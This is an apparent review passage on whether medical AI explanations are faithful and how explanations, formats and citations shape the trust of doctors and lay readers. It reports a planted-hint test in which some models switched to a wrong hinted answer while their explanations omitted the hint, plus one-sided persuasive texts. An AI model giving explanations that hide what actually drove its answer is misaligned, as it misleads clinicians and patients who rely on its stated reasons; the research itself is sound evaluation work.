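Liao and colleagues asked the models to give only the letter of an answer, so their audit shows how the models used the evidence but not whether an explanation would have described that use. A researcher could test this by comparing the findings a model cites with the ones that changed its score. The comparison would also reveal influential findings that the explanation omits, like the flight in the worked example.

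### Patients who could not exist

Deleting the sputum from the woman's notes leaves no record of whether she has any, and a model may respond to that omission. A question with "REDACTED" in the middle of a sentence is even more unusual. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work in which such markers made little difference, but acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect.

In 200 cases, Liao and colleagues compared deleting a finding with writing that it was "not specified". The number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 in the model BioMistral and from 0.61 to 0.14 in OpenBioLLM, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 in Qwen. For two of the five models, most of the apparent misuse of evidence depended on how the researchers had hidden the finding.

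They used this comparison as a filter. From 300 suspicious interactions, they kept those that persisted when they changed the prompt's wording, the order of the options and the method of hiding a finding. That left 120, and the share that reviewers confirmed as failures rose from 55% to 80%.

Another solution is to describe two realistic patients who differ in one detail. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, a set of 217 such pairs from maternal and child health, in which the detail changes the correct diagnosis. If a model gives both patients the same diagnosis, it has failed to use the detail. The doctor could give the model a second version of the woman's notes in which one calf is swollen. If the answer changed, that would show that the model responds to a swollen calf. But Jiang and colleagues point out that a change in output doesn't by itself show that the original explanation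 was faithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can also influence the answer themselves, instead of having to work out what influenced it, as in the tests so far. They ask a question normally, then again with an added line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", where B is wrong. If the answer switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it.

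Afolabi and colleagues did this with the same 100 exam questions.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

ChatGPT-5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 chose the hinted answer for about three-quarters or more of the questions, and none of their explanations mentioned the hint. Claude's explanations mentioned it about half the time, but Claude was equally likely to follow the hint whether or not they did. Correct hints changed 9% to 14% of the answers, and none of the models' explanations mentioned them.

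A program searched for mentions of the hint by looking for phrases such as "according to the hint", so it may have missed subtler ones, though manual checks of a sample agreed with its results. The prompt also limited explanations to two to four sentences. A model could reasonably treat a user's statement about the correct answer as information, which might justify following the hint but not presenting clinical findings as the whole reason for the answer.

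This is the clearest evidence in the three audits that an explanation can leave out what determined the answer. It doesn't show how often that happens when the prompt contains no hint. It is most relevant to a doctor who includes her own diagnosis in the prompt, because "I'm fairly sure this is pneumonia" is also a hint.

In a related test, Afolabi and colleagues ordered the options in three solved examples so that the correct answer was always B, then gave the models a question whose correct answer was not B. The models wrongly chose B for only 1% or 2% of the questions. No explanation mentioned the position of the answer, but the position had hardly any influence, so the result neither supports nor undermines the explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that such patterns did sway the models of the time.

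### Asking again in different words

Harmless changes should not alter the answer or the reasons given for it. Bolla and colleagues compared the concepts that a model cited in different runs of the same question. They divided the number of concepts that two lists shared by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 11%. The six models averaged between 3% and 13%, which means that two explanations from the same model typically shared one concept or none.

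Differences in wording may explain part of this. A program that compares words would count "fast pulse" in one run and "tachycardia" in another as two different concepts. On a separate measure, which compared the meaning of the full explanations, most of the models scored about 0.8 or 0.9 out of 1. That measure may overstate the agreement, though, because any two texts about the same patient will resemble each other.

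Different models also gave different reasons for the same answer. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. A doctor who gets "pneumonia" from two models can't assume that both relied on the same findings.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o-mini wrote three new versions of each question. MedGemma kept its answer in 90% of them and OpenBioLLM in 49%. Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question. The original case of the newborn girl names a small jaw and a cleft palate, but in the excerpt that Bolla and colleagues print, the version that changed the answer refers instead to "distinct facial features".

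When a model gives different reasons for the same answer on separate runs, each set may still be accurate, because the model may process the question differently each time. But one explanation is then a poor guide to what the model will rely on next time. Getting the same reasons on every run doesn't prove that they produced the answer, since a model can repeat an unfaithful explanation.

### What readers can judge

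All these tests require running the model several times. Even an expert reader can't tell from a single explanation whether it is faithful.

Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude and Gemini to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5's replies more accurate (4.03 out of 5) than Claude's (3.65) or Gemini's (3.49). The lay readers trusted the models about equally. They also found ChatGPT-5's replies harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete.

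The study describes the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but the physicians rated the replies for logic, accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm, without seeing how a reply changed when the input did. ChatGPT-5, which they rated best, was one of the two models that never mentioned the planted hint. These results don't contradict each other, because the ratings and the hint test used different questions, but they show why high ratings can't replace the test.

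### From exam questions to patients

In the Afolabi and Bolla audits, all the deletion and hint tests used multiple-choice exam questions. An exam question is short, its author chose every detail for a purpose, and the correct answer is among the options. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that success on exam questions only weakly predicts success on real cases, and that the ranking of models can reverse between the two. Liao and colleagues used patient cases, some in the style of published case reports, but also gave the models a list of diagnoses to choose from.

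Deleting a finding is harder in a real patient record, because the same finding may appear in a dozen notes and a researcher would have to remove every mention, including indirect ones such as a prescription for the condition. Jiang and colleagues found no test of faithfulness for free-text reasoning over long records. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because few explanations would pass a strict test and few are likely to be wholly unrelated to the answer.

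A doctor can still run a small version of the test on one patient. She could ask the model for the most likely diagnosis five times with the full notes, then five times without the cough and sputum. If it answers "pneumonia" every time with them and "clot" every time without them, its answer depends heavily on those symptoms, and she should check that they were recorded correctly. If the answer never changes, she has learned little, because the fever alone may be enough to produce it.

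### What US regulators mean by the "basis" of a recommendation

Explanations can also affect whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded software from this regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions. Its purpose must also include enabling the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

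FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, is its current guidance on these criteria. It isn't binding, and developers may meet the law in other ways. A presentation from March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), lists what the agency recommends that developers provide under the fourth criterion:

- the software's purpose and intended users;
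- the medical information it needs as input;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown.

The "basis" is therefore mostly the evidence behind the software and the facts about the patient. Nothing on the list requires a developer to show that the reasons on the screen produced the recommendation. Software that cited the woman's fever could satisfy the list even if an ablation showed that the fever had made no difference.

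That approach has some merit, because a doctor can check the cited findings against the record and her own knowledge, and judge whether they support pneumonia, without knowing how the model reached its answer. But she couldn't tell from that check or from the validation results if a remark in her own prompt had determined the answer.

Whether the FDA regulates software that assesses a suspected clot may depend more on the urgency of the decision than on the software's explanation. The FDA considers urgency under the fourth criterion because it reasons that automation bias increases when a clinician has too little time to consider other information. Its examples of software that fails the criterion include a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours and one that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis. Software designed to assess possible lung clots in an emergency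 department would probably fail for the same reason, however well it explained its answers, and the FDA would regulate it as a device.

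## How written explanations change confidence: the skin-disease experiments

Most readers see an explanation once and can't run tests like these before deciding whether to believe it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied how different explanations affect that decision when people diagnose skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

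### What the lay participants saw

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training read a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), such as an irregular border. Each person then looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. Half the photographs showed melanomas.

An image classifier that the researchers had trained made a prediction for every photograph. They didn't alter its predictions, but they chose the photographs so that each person saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones, which is close to the classifier's real accuracy. Each person saw one of four displays:

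- the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it;
- a heat map of the photograph;
- three similar photographs with the diagnosis that the classifier had predicted;
- a short text by GPT-4V, an older language model that can also process images.

Some participants gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's prediction from the start and later reconsidered their answer with the prediction hidden.

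The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's prediction, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis in a few bullet points, without inviting it to disagree. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its prediction, so its text could match the classifier's reasoning only by luck. In effect, the researchers asked for a one-sided argument for whichever diagnosis the classifier had predicted, melanoma or a mole, and presented it to readers as an explanation.

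### Lay readers followed the text more, right or wrong

Accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | All images | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

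In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes the effects of text as "about 13%" and "about 21%". These are percentage points, not relative changes. The preprint likewise reports the difference between the overall figures of 69.7% and 75.8% as a 6.1% rise. Weighting the two text results by the ten right and two wrong predictions gives 13.4 × 10/12 − 21.1 × 2/12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the overall gain for text.

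Text lowered accuracy more when the prediction was wrong than it raised accuracy when the prediction was right, but this doesn't mean that people found wrong text more persuasive. Suppose they would have got about 70% of both kinds of image right without help. A correct prediction could then raise their accuracy by at most 30 points, while a wrong one could lower it by up to 70. On that assumption, correct text produced 45% of the largest possible change and wrong text produced 30%, while the prediction alone produced 29% and 21%. Text therefore increased both effects by about half, making people follow the classifier more without making them much better at recognising its mistakes.

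The evidence that text made people follow the prediction more is stronger than the evidence that it made them do worse when the prediction was wrong. With wrong predictions, the difference between showing text and showing the prediction alone could be due to chance (p = .108). However, text significantly widened the gap between how well people did with right and wrong predictions (p = .035).

Lay people still had the largest average gain with text, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If they behaved the same way with other classifiers, text would beat the prediction alone whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. They would gain from a classifier with text only if it was right more than about 61% of the time. So by average accuracy alone, text would be the better choice with any classifier accurate enough to help them.

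Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary visit to the doctor as equal mistakes. Across all four displays, AI mostly helped people avoid mistaking moles for cancer. It raised accuracy by 11.1 points for moles but by only 0.5 points for melanomas, and the melanoma gain could easily be due to chance.

### Whether vague explanations were more convincing

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news story about the study (Zewe), reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint supports a narrower claim. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed an explanation as low quality if its average was below 3 out of 5 on either scale. When the prediction was right but the explanation was low quality, text raised non-experts'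 accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than similar images. When the prediction was right and the explanation was high quality, text had no significant advantage.

Poor text therefore seems to persuade people more than a poor picture does. The preprint's estimates also suggest that, when the prediction was right, low-quality text produced a larger gain than high-quality text. But the two kinds of text accompanied different photographs, which could explain the difference. The "low quality" category also included incorrect explanations, which aren't necessarily vague.

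Vague text may persuade readers because it is hard to prove wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented warning signs, but more often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for a melanoma, and the text read, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay reader could see from the photograph that this was roughly true and take it as confirmation. They would need medical knowledge to realise that benign moles can also be asymmetrical, which makes asymmetry weaker evidence than the text implies.

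### Confidence, and seeing the AI first

Lay people's average confidence rose by about two percentage points with text explanations, the same as with the prediction alone. But when the prediction was wrong, their confidence correlated less strongly with their accuracy when they saw text than when they saw the other displays (p < .001). This correlation shows whether the more confident people were more often right, but not whether they were well calibrated.

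Seeing the AI's prediction first made no clear difference to final accuracy for lay people (p = .650) or for the physicians in the second experiment (p = .572). Everett and colleagues' trial comparing the two orders also found no clear difference in final scores.

Seeing the AI first may have made people defer to the classifier more. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were wrong every time the classifier was wrong. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase wasn't significant for any display. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw text. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu describing this as "particularly strong deference". But the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups, or about 19 per group, so 19 points is three or four people.

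### What happened with physicians

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task than the lay people, so the two groups' results can't be compared directly. Each physician looked at 12 photographs, with no medical history, and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Most photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a lymphoma that affects the skin. On average, 9.5 of the 12 predictions were right.

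Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. All four displays improved on that.

| Display | Gain in correct first diagnoses (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 |
| Heat map | 21.6 |
| Similar images | 21.0 |
| Text | 17.7 |

The gain with text was 8.1 points smaller than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger). Text may have been less useful to physicians than the prediction alone, or just as useful, but they did much better with text than with no AI.

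The physicians' larger problem was relying too little on the classifier. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the classifier was right about 79% of the time. The correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time. Many probably thought the classifier's suggestion was possible but listed it second or third.

When the prediction was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, because a physician can check an explanation against what she already knows. That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because physicians who were right 11.5% of the time had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis kept the same score, so many could have followed bad advice without changing the results.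 Counting how often they adopted the classifier's wrong answer would be a better test.

The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to count as deferential (p = .037). This comparison has a similar weakness, because less knowledgeable people would count as deferential more often even if they were no more willing to follow the classifier. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time would get two difficult photographs wrong about 78% of the time without any influence from AI, and would then count as deferential if the classifier was wrong on both.

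Text seemed to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference (p = .018). When predictions were wrong, confidence also matched accuracy better with text than with the other explanations. The researchers suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder, but didn't test this. The reported correlation and its p-value imply that the text group in this analysis had only about 26 physicians, so the finding needs to be replicated with more physicians.

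Specialists may benefit more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with predictions alone (p = .013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system.

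### Why longer answers seem more likely to be right

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation for the lay results in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The probability a language model assigns to its answer can measure its confidence, but readers usually see only the words. The researchers compared how well the model's probability and the readers' confidence each matched the model's accuracy, and called the difference the calibration gap.

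In one study, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' own probabilities favoured the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations favoured it only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

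Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only about half right. People used to better performance would expect more. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

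In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Readers were least confident in these bare statements and most confident in the long explanations. But the extra words didn't help them recognise correct answers. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, and the evidence pointed to no real difference.

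Readers were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, so that low-probability answers had unsure wording. In those cases, the calibration gap was much smaller and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation using answers already collected, so it does not show that a system that adjusts its wording would work as well in live use.

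When the wording matched the model's probability, participants' confidence was better calibrated, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find the right answer even if they suspected that the model was wrong. A doctor who learns that a model is unsure about a clot has more options, because she can order a scan.

In the skin experiments, the wording gave readers no such warning. The prompt told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, so its explanations could sound equally sure whether the prediction was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident.

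The two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely the model was to be right, while Xu and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their own diagnosis. This may be why adding text to the classifier's prediction made lay people follow the classifier more often without making them more confident on average.

### Text that describes the wrong case

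If readers treat the presence of reasons as a sign of quality, text about something else might work almost as well. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this using household electricity use rather than medicine. A program predicted each week's consumption, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote texts explaining its predictions. The same two models also rated the texts, standing in for human readers.

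In one experiment, the raters judged how large the error in each prediction was. All of them saw the program's data, and some also saw a text about that week or a placebo text about a different week.

| What the raters saw | Judgements correct | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Text about that week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Text about a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

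Neither the correct text nor the placebo significantly improved accuracy. The correct text raised confidence (p = .002), and the placebo raised it almost as much, though not quite significantly (p = .051). All the differences in confidence were small, and in another experiment the text had no significant effect of its own on confidence (p = .62).

The effect was larger when the researchers corrupted the program's input, for example by making past winter consumption look far too low. Raters without text recognised 30% of the resulting predictions as unreliable, while raters with text recognised only 15%. The models that wrote the texts had described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. A similar error in medicine would be an explanation that treated a faulty thermometer's reading as a real fever. Lukassen and colleagues tested no human readers, so it is unknown whether people would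 miss as many of these errors.

### What an opposing text might change

All the texts in these studies explained or defended a single answer. None of the experiments gave readers a second text arguing against that answer, so the results can't show how a two-sided argument would affect accuracy or confidence.

In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations of both sides reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. The same trade-off would be harmful in the skin experiment, because the classifier was right on ten images and wrong on two. People would have to gain five percentage points of accuracy on the two to offset each point they lost on the ten. The physicians' main problem was that they ranked many correct suggestions too low, and a case against the prediction could make this worse.

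Xu and colleagues' first experiment could easily include a fifth group that sees the prediction along with two texts, one arguing for melanoma and the other for a mole. For the irregular mole, the second text might point out that benign moles can be asymmetrical, which a lay reader needed to know. But GPT-4V could also write an equally plausible case for a mole when the patient had melanoma, and a reader who believed it might not see a doctor.

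The results on length and wording suggest that a doctor who asks for both sides should request two texts of similar length. If the case for a clot is three times as long as the case against it, she may find it more convincing for that reason alone. She should also ignore how certain each text sounds, because she asked for the strongest case both times.

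## How explanation format and citations change physicians' decisions

In the skin-disease experiments, every text was a few bullet points defending the classifier's prediction. A model can also give a doctor a bare answer, a ranked list, a chain of thought, or an answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. In one 2026 experiment, radiologists did best with a chain of thought. In another, physicians often gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Neither experiment included arguments against the model's answer.

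### Doctors agree more with a diagnosis that comes with reasons

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), an early, small study, measured how explanations affect doctors' agreement with a diagnosis. It gave three experienced doctors 500 short descriptions of patients' complaints, each with the diagnosis that the patient's own doctor had recorded. Each case also included a one-sided explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote when prompted to explain why the complaints fitted the diagnosis. The doctors decided whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, and later judged mostly the same cases again without the explanations.

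| Doctor | Agreed only with the explanation | Agreed only without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years' experience | 38 | 11 |
| 9 years' experience | 39 | 17 |
| 28 years' experience | 48 | 7 |

Explanations raised agreement by about 5 to 9 percentage points, a significant increase for each doctor. But all three saw the explained version first, so they may have become stricter with practice. The study also can't show whether the extra agreement was justified, because the doctors saw only the complaints, and the only standard was the diagnosis they were judging.

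The doctors often missed errors in the explanations. In the 388 cases where all three accepted the diagnosis, at least one doctor found a fault in 30% of the explanations, but two or more did in only 5%. Umerenkov and colleagues looked at the faults that only one doctor had reported and found that many were real. The common ones included symptoms the patient didn't have and nonexistent links between symptoms and diseases.

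### Three formats for a radiology diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), using 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of published puzzles. Each case had about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their own diagnosis, and only a complete one counted as correct, so "metabolic toxicity" wasn't enough for a case of manganese poisoning.

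The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or to see one of three outputs from GPT-4, including any mistakes it had made:

- The short answer gave one diagnosis, with no explanation or a brief one that mostly repeated the case. It averaged 63 words.
- The differential diagnosis listed five conditions, from most to least likely, in about 209 words.
- The chain of thought reasoned step by step to one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

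| What radiologists saw | People | Model's diagnosis correct | Gain over no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% first on the list, 80% anywhere on it | 2.5 |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 |

The chain of thought outperformed the differential by 9.7 points (P = .004) and was the only format that clearly outperformed no AI (P = .001). It also outperformed the short answer by 7.2 points, but this advantage is less certain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points, P = .040).

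The differential format named alternatives without arguing for and against each one, so this result doesn't show that considering alternatives is unhelpful. Spitzer and colleagues say in one place that each diagnosis came with a short justification, but in another that the list gave no explicit reasoning for each. Neither description mentions evidence against a diagnosis. With 209 words for five diagnoses, the model had about 42 for each. For the woman with chest pain, this format would list pneumonia, a clot and viral pleurisy, perhaps with a sentence in favour of each, and leave the doctor to find the evidence against each.

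### What happened when the model was wrong

Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. The ranges in the table cover cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it had errors. For the differential, a match means the radiologist gave the first diagnosis on the list.

| What radiologists saw | Matched a correct diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
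|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the differential gave the model's wrong diagnosis at least twice as often as the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of conditions that aren't on it. They cite 1978 research in which people had trouble noticing missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. But their experiment didn't test this explanation. The model also made different mistakes in each format, so the three groups weren't always judging the same wrong answers.

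Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw a short answer with hardly any explanation. This comparison doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The chain of thought seems to have helped in a different way. The percentages imply that radiologists matched a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 in about 74 of every 100 cases with the chain of thought and 67 with the short answer, which accounts for the whole 7-point gap between the groups. More than half of that difference could come from a single case, because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of 20 cases correctly when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. The rest would come from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses more often.

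Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the model's accuracy. After they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the chain of thought than with either of the other formats. But the chain of thought had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. On these cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the differential, 89.6% with the short answer and 77.6% without AI. The percentages suggest there were only eight such cases, and they were easy enough to leave little room for improvement.

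Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that asked its doctors to choose would have learned little about which format improved diagnoses.

### Adding reasoning to a list

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found the reverse of the radiology result. Their physicians gained from a list of likely diagnoses but gained little from the reasoning that followed. The researchers gave each of 28 physicians at a hospital in Chengdu five real cases of rare blood diseases. The physicians diagnosed each case first alone, then after seeing ChatGPT-o1's ten most likely diagnoses, and finally after reading the model's reasoning and analysis.

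The physicians' scores rose significantly after they saw the list, but didn't rise significantly again after they read the reasoning. Nearly all the improvement was among doctors who had recently finished their residency and specialists in other fields. Blood specialists, who started with higher scores, didn't improve significantly.

A list probably helps most when the doctor wouldn't have thought of the disease. Many physicians see only a few patients with rare diseases in their careers, and recognising the name may be enough for them to see how the findings fit together. In the radiology study, by contrast, a specialist could have thought of most of the listed conditions without help. However, the reasoning in Yu's study always came after the list, so we can't tell from the results how much the reasoning would have helped on its own.

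Yu and colleagues call the model's output "biased" when its ten suggestions omit the correct diagnosis. The odds that a physician would fail to improve were about 46 times as high with biased output, and the reasoning didn't restore the lost benefit. This result mostly follows from the definitions, so it isn't strong evidence that wrong output misleads doctors. A physician improved only by naming the correct diagnosis, which the model hadn't supplied, and reasoning about ten wrong diagnoses was unlikely to reveal it. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, as can happen when almost nobody in one group improves. Some physicians' answers did get worse, which is better evidence of harm, but most of the result could be a missed benefit.

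Physicians also rated the model's information much lower when it left out the correct diagnosis. They gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone recognised the bad output while using it.

### Deliberate errors and trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with planted errors, which gives a clearer measure of harm. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources.

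Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could consult the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

| Outcome | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (percentage points) |
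|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

Both differences are too large to be due to chance. They understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the averages include three cases with no planted errors. If those three cases were unaffected, the unadjusted figures imply that the share of correct first choices fell from about 90% to 62% on the other three. The reasoning score depended partly on whether physicians listed appropriate evidence for and against their diagnoses, so the errors may have affected more than the final answer.

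The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained physicians. It can't show whether training reduced the problem, because every participant was trained. Like the mammogram study, it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given partly bad advice did worse than they would have on their own.

The trial by Qazi and colleagues also does not show that fluent writing caused the errors to spread, because it had no group that saw the same wrong diagnoses without the surrounding text. Sánchez considers it plausible that a language model's confident tone makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

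### Citations and appropriate reliance

Links to sources should make errors easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested such links in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passes relevant text to a language model. The model returned only the letter of a multiple-choice answer and the passages it had used, so physicians saw citations without a written argument.

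The participants were 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, about half an hour's work, which gave 736 pairs of answers. For every question, the physician:

1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw CORA's answer and the cited passages;
3. judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer;
4. kept or changed the original answer.

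Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered without help, so some of the gain could come from thinking about each question twice.

An average gain can hide an increase in dangerous mistakes, so Chanda and colleagues used two measures that count only the answers where reliance could make a difference. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician adopted the model's answer, out of those where the physician was initially wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the physician kept the original answer, out of those where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. The ideal is 100% on both, but a physician who always followed the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never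 followed it would score the opposite.

| Who was right at first | Good response | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA | Physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Only the physician | Physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

When physicians found no supportive citation, they switched to CORA's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 8% of those where it was wrong. When they thought a citation was supportive, they switched in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and 65% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Apparent support made physicians follow CORA more often, but they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

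Even so, physicians were usually right to switch when a citation looked supportive. CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 such disagreements in the table. It was also right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without apparent support, but physicians switched in only 19 of those. Overall, they rejected CORA's right answer 61 times and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 17 times. The counts imply that CORA was right for 87.5% of all 736 answers, so physicians would have scored higher by always copying it.

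The 17 abandoned answers still matter, because a patient is worse off when the system leads a doctor to give up a correct diagnosis. A hospital may accept a smaller average gain to prevent this.

### What the citation study can't show about causes

Chanda and colleagues confirm that the physicians rated the citations themselves and that supportive citations were not randomly assigned, so the percentages describe an association. A physician who knew little about a skin condition might be more likely both to accept a passage as support and to abandon a correct guess. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer might also read its sources more generously, although the physicians were told to judge the support separately from whether the answer was correct. The result for wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions, 23 of them with apparent support.

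Also, no group saw CORA's answers without citations. In an earlier experiment cited by Chanda and colleagues, citations raised people's trust in a model's answers even when they were chosen at random. This suggests that the mere presence of a source can influence people, but the participants weren't experts, and the experiment measured their reported trust, not whether they changed a diagnosis.

In other respects, the conditions favoured careful reading. Physicians had to assess every passage before they could change an answer, and the system highlighted the relevant sentences. It also hid the titles of the sources, so physicians couldn't be swayed by the name of a famous textbook. Chanda and colleagues propose, as one safeguard, an explicit check before a doctor revises an answer. There is reason to doubt this safeguard, because these physicians had done such a check and many were still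 misled.

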